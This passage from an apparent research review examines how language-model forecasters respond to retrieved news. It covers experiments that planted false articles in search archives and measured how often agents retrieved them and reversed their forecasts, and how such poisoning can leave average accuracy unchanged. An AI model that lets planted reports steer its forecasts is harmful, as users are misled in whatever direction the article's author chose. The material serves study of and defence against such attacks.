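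In another case, a model was asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. It first took MATS to be an academic programme that had opened applications in March before, and correctly answered YES. It switched to NO after seeing retrieved snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Articles about a trucking show have a likelihood ratio of 1 for this question, so they should not have moved the forecast. The model made its mistake when it decided what the evidence was about, before weighing it.

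Karkar and Chopra's third case is weaker. A model was asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Its forecast rose from 0.34 to 0.54 after it read about record highs, but the index was not above that level on the day. They call this an overconfident bet caused by recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest news. But the update implies a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, and 0.54 is close to even odds. The moderate change produced a wrong answer because it moved the forecast across the line from NO to YES.

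### News about the war in Ukraine

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, examine whether the news itself misleads models, while all the studies so far examine whether models use it well. They collected 111 Polymarket contracts on the war in Ukraine, 65 about territory (for example, whether Russia would capture a given city by a given date) and 46 about diplomacy. Four models made about 93,000 predictions of the contracts' prices, up to seven days ahead.

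In the simplest condition, a model received a description of the contract and its current price. Other conditions added a price chart, English-language news, or all the English material, which also included a map of the front and traders' comments. A final condition added Ukrainian military sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview served as a control because its training data extended past the contracts' resolution and included many of the outcomes.

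For the three models that did not know the outcomes, the average forecast of a Russian capture seven days ahead rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points above the reference price when they were given all the English material. The material's pushes towards capture were wrong 64 to 72 percent of the time. The rate was 72 percent for the model that knew the outcomes, about the same as for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the distortion "originates primarily in the sources, not the models".

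Some of their evidence supports this. All four models erred in the same direction, Ukrainian sources reduced the average bias in each model that received them, and the English material did no comparable harm to forecasts about diplomacy. A general fault in how models read would probably have affected the diplomacy forecasts too.

The error rate of 64 to 72 percent is weaker evidence than it looks because only 3 of the 65 territorial contracts resolved YES. The price of the other 62 eventually fell to zero. Even in a fair market, the price of an unlikely event tends to slip a little most weeks and very occasionally jump. Upward pushes would therefore be wrong more than half the time even if the articles were perfectly balanced. Khandoga and colleagues tested their figures against 50 percent, which is the wrong comparison for such contracts. The tendency of these prices to slip could also explain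 why knowing the outcomes made no difference to the error rate, and why the models' downward predictions seemed to contain useful information.

The market itself overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points. The paper presents the models' 3.4 points as nearly matching this error, although it measures the models against market prices and the market against outcomes.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. The English material raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts by 2.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.5, even though both read the same text and, according to the paper, had the same training data. If the sources alone were responsible, the two should have moved by similar amounts. The next table compares each model's average error with the error from assuming that the price would stay the same. Positive numbers mean the model did worse.

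| Model | Price only | With English news | With all English material | With Ukrainian sources too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3% | −1.6% | +1.0% | −1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5% | +5.9% | +15.5% | +12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | +12.9% | +16.9% | +19.4% | +15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (knew outcomes) | −10.4% | −9.6% | −9.4% | not tested |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the additional error came from the chart, the map and the traders' comments, and only a small part came from news articles alone. So attributing the problem to English news, as the paper does, doesn't fit the model that the problem affected most. The changes in error are also uncertain, since none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

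The last row is relevant to the argument from missing knowledge. When the material raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's forecasts, it was wrong as often as when it raised the other models' forecasts, but it barely increased Gemini's overall error. Stored outcomes may have kept the increases in its forecasts small, but Gemini is also a newer model and may handle news better for other reasons.

Khandoga and colleagues support their claim about framing by counting phrases in the models' written reasoning. "Advance into" appeared 77 times in connection with Russia and never with Ukraine, and "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times, with no equivalent for Ukraine. Because the counts don't cover the articles, they can't show where the framing began. Many of the questions also asked whether Russia would capture a particular place, which would make Russia the natural subject of such sentences.

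The study shows that selective sources tended to push models' forecasts in one direction, but Bayes' rule suggests that the size of the shift was at least partly due to the models themselves. Reports of a Russian advance were presumably common during failed offensives as well as successful ones. Suppose such reports appear with probability 0.95 when a city will fall by the deadline and 0.8 when it won't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a 5 percent forecast should rise only to about 6 percent, however dramatic the coverage. A reader of only selective sources can't directly see what they leave out, but a forecaster that knew how rarely such advances end in a capture by a fixed date could allow for the omissions without any other source.

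### Why the studies disagree

The evidence of under-reaction and over-reaction doesn't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues compared the level of a forecast with the market's, while Igoe and colleagues measured how much forecasts changed. The biology results show that a model can fail in both ways at once. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to state probabilities that were too low, yet they changed those probabilities too much after each new result. Someone who saw only their final forecasts might have concluded that the models updated too little.

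The studies also used different standards for the right amount of movement. The Metaculus crowd had much more information than the models Yuan and colleagues tested, so matching its shifts would have required the models to respond to news they had never seen. In the biology study, the outcomes tested only the evidence the model had received. Its finding of over-reaction is therefore more convincing as a measurement, even though the evidence it used is less like news.

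A third difference is whether the model could see another forecast. The models in Prophet Arena and in the Ukraine study could see a market price, and in the Ukraine study the English material moved average forecasts by less than 3 points. The agents in *FutureSim* could see their own earlier predictions and stayed close to them. Lu and Zhang's forecaster could see neither, and ordinary retrieved news raised its average forecast by 16 points. A visible number may limit how far a model's forecast moves in a way that a base rate stored in its parameters does not.

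No experiment here has isolated that effect, and the forecasters also differed in size, the questions they answered and how much text they read. If the effect is real, showing a model the market price would make it harder to mislead with a false article, unless the article had already distorted that price.

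## What happens to the forecast when a retrieved article is false?

The studies of genuine news couldn't establish for certain how far a forecast should move. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by inventing a report, adding it to a news archive, and running the same forecaster with and without it. If the forecast changes by more than it does between two ordinary runs, the added report caused the difference. The forecast should still move somewhat, because the forecaster can't see who wrote the article and, as in the earlier bankruptcy example, a report is still some evidence even if people sometimes plant false ones.

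### Early tests

In July 2025, *FutureX*, a benchmark that scores AI agents on predictions of real events, tested the effect of false articles on five questions. Each question was paired with a fake web page supporting an unlikely outcome, such as the Utah Jazz winning the 2026 NBA title. The prompt gave four commercial research agents the question and a link to the page, described the page as breaking news, and asked them to look for more sources. Agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba followed the fake page every time, even though they had also retrieved other sources. Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, never followed it and refused to cite the site.

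The test shows that a false page can mislead such agents, but not how often one would. It used only five questions, the prompt described the page as reliable, and when a page failed to mislead the agent, the researchers rewrote it and tried again.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, changed the sources in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. Removing an influential source often changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. A model's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to which article mattered, and comparing forecasts with and without an article is better evidence.

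### Planted articles and small models

Lu and Zhang made that comparison on 500 resolved questions: 334 from Polymarket, 89 from the prediction site Manifold, 57 from Metaculus and 20 from the forecasting site INFER. They tested the standard Qwen forecaster, the version with a stricter filter and a prompt that stressed base rates, and a forecaster built on Hermes, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family.

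Lu and Zhang's results should be read against their clean runs, where retrieval had already raised the forecasts. Ordinary news worsened Hermes's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.226, and it had also made the standard forecaster less accurate. The average forecast rose with the number of documents, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. Questions that attract more coverage may differ in other ways, but the documents themselves probably have some effect. Adding five invented articles that gave both sides equal weight raised the standard forecaster's average by another 0.04.

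These balanced articles served as a control for the planted ones. The main measure is the reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts that moved to the planted articles' side of 0.5, out of those that started on the other side. The table gives the results for the standard forecaster, whose clean Brier score was 0.250.

| Five articles added | Opposing forecasts reversed | Brier score afterwards |
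|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30% upwards, 17% downwards | 0.272 |
| Supporting YES | 74% | 0.451 |
| Supporting NO | 62% | 0.217 |
| Supporting whichever side the clean forecast opposed | 69% | 0.346 |

When the same forecaster ran twice with nothing added, 12 percent of its forecasts crossed 0.5. One-sided articles raised the share of reversed forecasts by about 45 percentage points compared with balanced articles, whether they supported YES or NO. Without the balanced articles as a control, articles supporting YES would have looked considerably more persuasive than articles supporting NO, but much of that difference arose because the model tends to raise its forecast whenever it reads more.

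According to the paper's summary, five articles reversed 69 to 73 percent of forecasts "across three forecasters", but those figures come from only the two versions of Qwen. Hermes received only articles supporting YES, which reversed 76 percent of its opposing forecasts. The prompt that stressed base rates did not reduce reversals, and articles supporting YES reversed 77 percent when it was used.

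A single article supporting YES reversed 56 percent of forecasts, three reversed 70 percent and ten reversed 89 percent. Since 12 percent change sides anyway, the first article added 44 percentage points and the next nine together added 33. But reversal rates can exaggerate modest changes. The standard forecaster's average clean forecast was 0.49, so many of its forecasts may have been close enough to 0.5 for a small shift to reverse them. The average shift was 0.13 with one article and 0.27 with ten.

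The shift was larger when the search ranked a planted article highly. It averaged 0.26 when a planted article ranked first, 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was between seventh and twentieth, and close to zero when the search found none. Part of this pattern may arise because a planted article is more likely to rank first on a question with little genuine coverage, where the model has less evidence to weigh against it.

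False articles shifted some individual forecasts by 0.60 or more. The forecast that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by 30 June rose from 0.15 to 0.85, and the forecast that Nice would win the French football league rose from 0.25 to 0.85. The market probability was 0.01 for each, and neither happened. False articles also cut the forecast that the director Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune* from 0.95 to 0.15. The market probability was 0.83, and the question resolved YES.

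One of the five Tether articles reported that the company had filed for bankruptcy, which nearly states the outcome. The forecast's rise to 0.95 therefore looks more like the model repeating that claim without checking it than giving the evidence too much weight.

### The same experiment with newer models

Lu and Zhang note that larger models might be more sceptical than theirs. Zhang and Stadie tested five models from five companies: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They wrote one false article for each question. Of the questions, 183 were about share prices, and 308 were about sports, politics and economic releases and came from prediction markets and ForecastBench.

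On the stock questions, the model predicts a return over one or five days, and a reversal is a change from a predicted rise to a predicted fall or vice versa. The articles reported an invented event, such as a fine, but gave no share price or forecast, so the model had to infer the direction. On the market questions, the model gives a probability of YES. The articles for these questions could include figures and quotations but could not state the outcome.

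Zhang and Stadie studied how a forecaster responds to the false article separately from how often it finds the article. To test the response, they gave the forecaster five passages, with the false article first and four genuine ones after it.

| | Stock questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts reversed by the planted article | 82% | 74% |
| Opposing forecasts that reversed without it | 17% | 5% |
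| Decisions changed by the planted article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article in the same place | 22% | 17% |

The comparison rates in the second row come from different tests. For stocks, the researchers reran the clean forecaster. For market questions, they used runs in which the forecaster did its own search and didn't find the article. Stock forecasts change direction more easily by chance because many predicted returns are close to zero. The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the reversal rates because they count every change of decision, including moves between "up" and "no clear call" on stocks, and cover both forecasts that agreed with the article and those that opposed it.

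Newer models were no safer. On the market questions, the four models that Zhang and Stadie tested had reversal rates between 73 and 77 percent. On stocks, the rates ranged from 75 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97 percent for Grok 4.20.

The genuine article serves as a control showing that adding a new document isn't enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't show that false news moves models more than true news. The genuine articles were ones that the forecaster's own search had left out, while each false article reported a significant event that bore directly on the question. A real report of a 2.5-billion-dollar fine would presumably have moved a forecast about the company's shares just as far, and that change would have been correct.

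The researchers also screened the false articles. For the stock questions, they kept only those that had moved another model's forecast in the intended direction. For most of the market questions, a separate model checked each draft's direction and strength, and 188 of 230 drafts passed all the checks. The rates therefore apply to fairly persuasive articles, and a carelessly written one might have less effect.

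### Whether the forecaster finds the article

Exposure is the share of runs in which the planted article reaches the model's context. Zhang and Stadie measured it by adding the article to their archive and letting each system search as usual. Four of the five simple forecasters found the article in 2 to 4 percent of runs on stock questions. The fifth, which combined searches for matching words and similar meaning, found it in 15 percent. Its rate was 17 percent on the 60 questions that the researchers also gave to the larger systems.

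The researchers' versions of the two leading systems found the false article far more often. At least one of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents retrieved it in 88 percent of runs, and at least one of the Grok system's eight runs retrieved it 90 percent of the time. Each agent words its searches differently, so together they find articles, both real and false, that a single query would miss. Publishing eight versions of an article instead of one raised a simple forecaster's exposure only from 21 to 28 percent.

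The next table shows how often each system found the article in its own search, and how often its opposing forecasts reversed overall.

| Questions | Single search: found | Single search: reversed | AIA Forecaster: found | AIA Forecaster: reversed | Grok system: found | Grok system: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
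| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

For a simple forecaster, exposure and reading combine in a predictable way:

overall reversal = exposure × reversal when read + (1 − exposure) × reversal when missed

On politics questions, most of the simple forecaster's protection came from its single search finding the false article only 33 percent of the time. When the researchers placed the article in the context, 88 percent of opposing forecasts reversed, compared with about 5 percent of market forecasts when the search missed it. The formula gives an overall reversal rate of 0.33 × 0.88 + 0.67 × 0.05, or 32 percent, close to the measured 31 percent.

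The same formula overpredicts reversals on stocks, so the figure of about 90 percent needs some care. The Grok system reversed 93 percent of opposing stock forecasts when every run received the article, and its own search found the article 90 percent of the time. The formula therefore predicts a reversal rate above 80 percent, but the measured rate was 41 percent. The likely reason is that a run of the whole system counts as exposed if even one of its eight forecasts used the article, and one changed forecast may not be enough to reverse the average. On politics, where the predicted and measured rates nearly agree, most of the eight forecasts probably used it.

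With a single search, the reversal rate on stocks was 33 percent, mostly because of the ordinary instability of small stock forecasts. The AIA Forecaster's rate was no higher, but the false article caused most of its reversals.

In one run on Disney shares, the Grok system's eight forecasts first averaged a five-day rise of 1.4 percent, with seven of them positive. Its search then found an invented report that American regulators had fined the company 2.5 billion dollars. The average changed to a fall of 2.4 percent, with seven of the eight forecasts negative. The output for one forecast listed the fine alongside real concerns about broadcasting licences and hot weather in Florida, and said that together they outweighed a successful film opening.

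The agents' extra reading helped in some cases, but additional genuine news protects a forecast only if the model gives it some weight. Each agent read about 22 passages, including the planted article, while a simple forecaster read five. With three of the models, the extra reading lowered the AIA Forecaster's reversal rate on stocks from 80 to 54 percent, even when every agent received the planted article. With Grok 4.20, the rate was 96 percent, almost the same as for a single call to that model.

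Both studies are preprints, and both planted their articles in private archives, so neither measured how quickly a search service on the open web would pick up such an article or how highly it would rank it. Zhang and Stadie's archives held only about 2,900 to 4,500 short passages each, which makes any one article easier to find. Their rebuilt versions of the two leading systems also left out live web access and the vendors' own ranking of results. But small archives don't fully explain why planted articles were found. Lu and Zhang's search covered a far larger archive and still retrieved 84 percent of them, perhaps because it ran six queries and kept twenty results.

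Genuine coverage can keep a false article from being retrieved. On questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, the simple forecaster found the planted article in only 5 percent of runs, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. When the researchers placed the article directly in the context for those questions, it reversed 88 percent of opposing forecasts.

### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

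On the 183 stock questions, the simple forecasters predicted the right direction 48 percent of the time with clean news and 52 percent of the time with the planted article, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who runs a forecaster might therefore miss an attack if they only watch for worse forecasts.

The average stayed level because two large changes cancelled out. The events described never happened, but the share price still had to go up or down, and the direction the article supported was right for 96 questions and wrong for 87.

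| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the planted article |
|---|---|---|
| Article's direction turned out right | 46% | 86% |
| Article's direction turned out wrong | 50% | 15% |

If s is the share of articles whose direction turns out right, the forecaster's accuracy after the attack is:

accuracy = 0.86 × s + 0.15 × (1 − s)

With s at 0.52, this gives an accuracy of 52 percent. If the planter were right only one time in ten, accuracy would fall to 22 percent, and anyone tracking it would notice. So the harm stays hidden only when the planter's guesses are about as good as the forecaster's. Here the forecaster was close to guessing even without planted articles, because it is hard to predict whether a share will rise over a few days. A forecaster that was right 60 percent of the time would have dropped to about 52 percent.

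The user is still worse off because the forecaster's errors, which used to go in both directions, now mostly go in the direction chosen by whoever planted the false article. Someone who wants people to sell a certain stock can get that result on the day it matters without hurting the forecaster's record.

In Lu and Zhang's results, the average effect of false articles depended heavily on which answer they supported. False articles supporting YES raised the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451, while those supporting NO lowered it to 0.217, an improvement. The clean forecasts were too high and 85 percent of the questions resolved NO, so lowering every forecast helped on average, even though the articles were false. It also ruined some good forecasts, such as the one about Villeneuve's film.

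Zhang and Stadie report accuracy only for stocks. On their market questions, the articles mostly supported the side that was less likely according to market prices. If the prices were at all informative, those articles would have been wrong more often than right, and average accuracy would probably have fallen.

### Does a stronger expectation protect a forecast?

Planted reports overturned some forecasts much more easily than others, even though the models had no stored answer to any of these questions, apart from one market result that Grok 4.20 may have known. The argument from missing knowledge, which holds that models accept planted reports because they have no stored answer to set against them, therefore doesn't explain the variation.

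A better version of the argument is that models are exposed where their expectations are weak. Bayes' rule says how strong an article must be to reverse a forecast. If the forecaster gives probability p to the side that the article opposes, the article should carry the forecast across 0.5 only if

likelihood ratio > p ÷ (1 − p)

An article should reverse a forecast of 0.6 only if its likelihood ratio against the forecast outcome is above 1.5. The threshold rises to 4 for a forecast of 0.8 and 19 for a forecast of 0.95. For the stable government, with its illustrative 0.999 probability of paying its debts, the threshold is 999. If models weighed articles against their prior expectations in this way, reversal rates should fall steeply as the clean forecast becomes more extreme.

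At first sight, the differences between subjects fit this explanation. With the article in context, the share of forecasts opposing it that reversed was 88 percent on politics, 83 percent on economic releases and 51 percent on sports. Models may well have firm expectations about sports because they have learned which teams and players are strong, and that decides many results.

The false articles about sport may simply have been weaker evidence, which would explain the results equally well. A report that a candidate has withdrawn can almost settle an election, but a report that a player is injured only changes the odds of a match. Weaker evidence should reverse fewer forecasts even if the models' expectations are no firmer. Zhang and Stadie checked that their articles pointed in the intended direction, but they did not match the strength of the evidence across subjects, so the experiment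 can't separate the two explanations. Although the paper describes the AIA Forecaster as "barely moved" on sports questions, 31 percent of its opposing sports forecasts reversed when its agents received the article.

Forecasts were also reversed less often when the outcome was further away. On 37 shares from ForecastBench, a simple forecaster reversed 72 percent of its opposing forecasts for the next 7 days and 54 percent for the next 30, while the Grok system's rate fell from 95 to 39 percent. With so few shares, the intervals for the simple forecaster overlap, and only the Grok system's drop is clearly larger than chance would explain. One possible reason for a drop is that more unrelated events can affect the price over a month, so the article is weaker evidence of the final direction. A model's background knowledge might also count for more, because share prices tend to rise over longer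 periods. Either would be a sensible response to the longer period, which a fully exposed model would not show.

When Lu and Zhang planted articles that contradicted the clean forecast, 53 percent of forecasts on Metaculus questions reversed, compared with 72 percent on Polymarket questions. They point out that Metaculus questions have longer horizons and more detailed rules for deciding the outcome. For example, an article about a draft law may not meet a rule that requires a signed one, so a model that reads the rule could reasonably change its forecast less. With only 57 Metaculus questions, the 53 percent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and the study didn't vary the horizon or the rules separately.

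In the most direct test of confidence, however, a false article reversed strong forecasts almost as often as opposing forecasts in general. Zhang and Stadie selected 83 stock questions on which the clean forecast opposed the article and predicted a return large enough for a user to act on. One planted article reversed 76 percent of these forecasts, compared with 82 percent of all opposing stock forecasts. Only 8 percent ended up too small to act on, so the models rarely settled near neutral. With three false articles instead of one, the reversal rate was still 76 percent.

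This counts against any simple claim that confident forecasts are safe, but the size of a predicted return is an odd measure of confidence. The threshold for a five-day question was a return of 1.5 percent, and the forecasting prompt describes moves of up to about 10 percent as typical. A model that predicts a rise of 2 percent may still consider a fall almost as likely. The 76 percent is therefore evidence of how models treat large predicted returns on questions where nobody has strong grounds for predicting a direction, and it is little evidence of what they would do with a probability of 0.98.

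Zhang and Stadie also tested whether the clean forecast has any influence once the model has read contradictory reports. On 41 stock questions, they put two false articles with opposite implications into the context. If the two are equally strong, their likelihood ratios cancel and the forecast should return to its clean value. Instead, the predicted returns grew to a median of 1.9 times their clean size. Forecasts agreed with the original planted article 44 percent of the time, and 41 percent of the time when the clean forecast had opposed that article. The clean forecast was therefore almost no help in predicting which article the model would follow.

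For Texas Instruments, changing the order of the two false articles turned a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The clean forecast was a rise of 0.6 percent. The model predicted a rise of 4 percent when the supply agreement came before the lawsuit, and a fall of 6.5 percent when the lawsuit came first. Order mattered less on average, by about 9 percentage points, and the articles' content mattered more. This is the strongest evidence in either study that a clean forecast can lose its influence completely, though again it comes only from stocks.

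Firmer expectations would most likely have come from the market questions, but the selection excluded the firmest. The 188 questions taken directly from Polymarket and Kalshi had to have a price between 0.05 and 0.95, and prices below 0.15 or above 0.85 could make up at most a third of each subject. On most of these questions, evidence with a likelihood ratio of less than 6 would have been enough to reverse a forecast that matched the market. A persuasive news report can easily be evidence that strong if it is true.

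Some of Lu and Zhang's questions had extreme market prices, but their small models' forecasts were less extreme. On the Bitcoin question, moving the probability to 0.85 would require a combined likelihood ratio of about 560 starting from the market's 0.01, but about 32 starting from the model's own 0.15. The model was vulnerable before it read any false text, because its clean forecast gave far too high a probability to an event that informed people considered nearly impossible.

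Neither paper sorts its results by closed-book forecast or includes a set of questions on which the models were nearly certain. The claim of full exposure therefore has mixed support. It is close to true for short-term share prices, and Grok 4.20 reversed its forecast 97 percent of the time. But the claim is too strong for future events in general, since almost half of the sports forecasts that opposed an article did not reverse when the article was placed at the top of the model's context.

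Results on ordinary facts further weaken the argument that models defer because they have no stored answer. In the 2026 experiment on film directors and similar facts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer at least 98 percent of the time after reading a single false sentence, even on subjects they were likely to know. The forecasting models in Zhang and Stadie's study had no stored answer, yet they reversed less often. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, because the forecasting models also had to weigh four genuine passages. But if a stored answer protected a model from a false passage, the forecasting models should have reversed more often.

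## Why does doubt about an article not change the forecast?

A forecaster that can't check an event might still resist a planted article if something about it seems wrong. Zhang and Stadie tested whether models notice planted articles. They took 195 of the five-passage contexts in which they had placed a false article and showed each of the 975 passages separately to four models. They gave each model the date and asked whether the passage was fabricated, without mentioning a forecast.

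| Model | False articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The researchers conclude that the models cannot tell a false article from genuine news. They reason that any event after the knowledge cutoff is unfamiliar to a model, whether or not it happened.

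A second result makes that conclusion look too strong. When the prompt said that exactly one of the five passages was false, the models picked the right one in 94 percent of contexts. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. At the rates in the table, even a model that guessed among the passages it had called fabricated would succeed only a little over 40 percent of the time. The models could evidently rank passages by how suspicious they were, even though they said "fabricated" far too readily when they saw one passage alone. (The false article came first in these contexts, so its position may have helped if the researchers kept the order.)

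But the models' ability to rank passages by suspicion doesn't mean they can tell which one is true. Zhang and Stadie also changed a single fact in genuine articles and asked three of the models whether the results were fabricated. The models called 35 percent of the altered articles fabricated, compared with 34 percent of the unaltered ones. So when they flagged wholly invented articles, they were probably reacting to the style or to how surprising the events were. One model, Cohere's Command A, wrote most of the false stock articles, and its style may have been recognizable.

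The models can't verify an event, but they have some information about whether an article was invented. How much that information should matter depends on how common false articles are. A verdict of "fabricated" is 98/46, or about 2.1, times as likely for a false article as for a genuine one. If one article in ten is false, the verdict should raise the probability that this one is false from 10 to 19 percent. If one in a hundred is false, the probability should rise only from 1 to 2 percent. Giving the verdict little weight could therefore be sensible. The 94 percent result depended on the model being given the information that one passage was false, which a forecaster in actual use would not have.

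### Doubts in the written reasons

The stock forecasting prompt warned the model that the evidence might be unreliable and told it to weigh that evidence critically, but also told it never to refuse to give a number.

To see whether the models raised doubts, Zhang and Stadie had Gemini 3.7 Flash read the written reasons for every forecast made with a false article in context. It judged whether the conclusion rested on the invented event and whether the reasons questioned whether the event was real. Words such as "unconfirmed" or "reportedly" counted as doubt, but a mention of ordinary market risks did not. One of the researchers spot-checked the judgments, a useful precaution because some of the forecasts were Gemini's own.

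With a single search, 95 percent of forecasts relied on the invented event and about 6 percent questioned it. Among the AIA Forecaster's individual agents, 77 percent relied on it and 4 percent questioned it. In the Grok system, 80 percent of the separate forecasts relied on it. Reading more articles made the agents less likely to rely on the false one, but no more likely to question it.

When asked whether an article was fabricated, the same models had said yes for nearly every false one. But the question is suggestive, and they also said yes for a great deal of genuine news. When forecasting with a single false article, the models may not doubt it until they are asked.

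A model trained to forecast from genuine news may also have learned to trust the articles because doing so improved its forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right on 86 to 94 percent of questions when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26 to 33 percent when they didn't. Some of that gap may be because the questions in the first group were easier. Rewarding a model for correct forecasts would do little to teach it to doubt articles if the ones in its training were nearly always real.

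The AIA Forecaster's supervisor, the agent that reviews the others' work, raised doubts more often. In 29 percent of Zhang and Stadie's runs with a planted article, it noted that the only evidence for the event was one wire report or that other coverage did not mention it. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average forecast only when the supervisor's confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

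This rule seems badly suited to doubts about a source. A supervisor that can't establish whether a fine was imposed has reason to report low confidence, which leaves the agents' average in place even if the false report has already shifted it. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor overrode the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had returned the article.

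### When two reports contradict each other

A model can notice a conflict without being especially suspicious of either article, as when one reports that a company has won a huge contract and another reports that it faces a huge lawsuit. In the experiment with two opposing false articles, 83 percent of the written reasons mentioned the conflict, compared with 11 percent when the context held only one false article. Yet none of the 614 forecasts hedged on direction. Zhang and Stadie found that models were just as likely to give a decisive number whether or not they had mentioned the conflict.

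On these 41 stock questions, 68 percent of forecasts made without a false article were too small for a user to act on. That share fell to 30 percent when the models saw one false article, and it was 31 percent when they saw two articles that disagreed. Adding the second article therefore did not make the models noticeably more cautious.

Combining several agents helped a little. In the AIA Forecaster, some agents followed one article and some followed the other, so their predictions partly cancelled out. As a result, 13 percent of the final forecasts shrank to less than half the size they had without false articles, compared with only 0.3 percent with a single search. But 61 percent of forecasts were too small to act on, still lower than the 76 percent without false articles.

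In the Texas Instruments forecasts, the order of the articles changed the predicted direction, but the answers did not show the conflict. When the supply agreement came first, the model wrote that the lawsuit was small relative to the company's market value and would take a long time to matter. When the lawsuit came first, the model called it the dominant evidence. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, but neither mentions the order of the articles.

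The required output format may partly explain this. The models had to give the predicted return first, then the direction, then two or three sentences of reasons. Unless a model had already reasoned privately, anything it wrote about the conflict came too late to affect the number. A single predicted return also expresses this kind of uncertainty poorly. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall 5 percent, the right prediction is zero, which looks the same as a forecast of no change. However, the models could have given a number near zero or answered "flat", and they mostly didn't.

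### Does the failure lie in choosing the answer?

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* that models often notice conflicting evidence but fail to take the conflict into account when they decide what to recommend. They simulated conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. In each one, they asked a general question and then a more specific one, asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and finally asked it to recommend an action. The system retrieved five documents at each turn and kept the earlier ones in context. The researchers planted misleading claims in 30 percent of the documents and varied when the claims appeared.

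They searched the third reply for words that acknowledge a conflict, and had a small language model judge whether the final recommendation was dangerous.

| Model | Acknowledged a conflict | Made a dangerous recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |

The models that acknowledged conflicts more often also gave more dangerous advice. For any one model, the danger rate differed by less than 10 points between conversations in which it acknowledged a conflict and those in which it didn't.

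Prompts that raised acknowledgement did not always make the advice safer. When Yu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty, acknowledgement rose from 51 to 87 percent and dangerous recommendations fell from 67 to 35 percent. The same prompt raised Llama's acknowledgement from 24 to 92 percent, but its dangerous recommendations also rose, from 39 to 47 percent.

These figures rest on poor measurements, as the researchers acknowledge. Their automated judge called 41 percent of a sample dangerous, while people called 15 percent dangerous, often because the judge mistook a discussion of risks for bad advice. The word "however" alone accounted for 41 to 68 percent of the acknowledgements. But the main finding held when human annotators checked it. By their labels, acknowledging a conflict changed each model's danger rate by at most about 2 points.

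The evidence that the problem grows with model size is weaker. Dangerous recommendations rose from 55 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 94 percent for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. But the researchers used a different judge for the largest model, and it overestimated danger even more than the other judge did. GPT-4o almost never gave dangerous advice under the ordinary prompt.

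To find where the failure occurs, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors from the turn where it reconciled the evidence. The classifier predicted whether the later recommendation would be dangerous with up to 64.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. In a comparison of 50 dangerous and 50 safe recommendations, the model's attention to words such as "conflicting" was two to four times as high when its advice was dangerous. They infer that the model had detected the conflict and went wrong when selecting an answer.

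The attention result counts against the idea that the model overlooked the conflict. But the classifier was most accurate at the start of the network, where the vectors mostly reflect the words in the text, so it may have picked up differences in wording rather than recognition of danger. Both results are also only correlations, because the researchers didn't change the internal signals to see whether the advice changed too. The experiments on memory heads and context heads did include that kind of test.

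Detecting a conflict also doesn't identify which document is wrong. When the models were given two opposing articles, most of their written reasons mentioned the conflict, which fits a failure at the moment of choosing. That explanation fits less well when they were given one false article, because they usually expressed no doubt that could have influenced the choice.

### Who published the report

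Someone who can't check an event can still ask who reported it. Lu and Zhang gave the same planted articles three kinds of publisher label. Articles supporting YES raised the average forecast by 0.215 when labeled with major wire services, 0.212 with obscure websites, and 0.214 with the outlets most common in the archive. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where an article came from.

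But the labels may never have reached the model that made the forecast. It read summaries, and the instructions for writing them were to include information that would help a forecaster, with no mention of naming the publisher. The summaries could also have removed other warning signs. The false Tether report was labeled reuters.com and quoted "Jane Doe", an analyst at "XYZ Investment Bank", whom most human readers would recognize as a placeholder.

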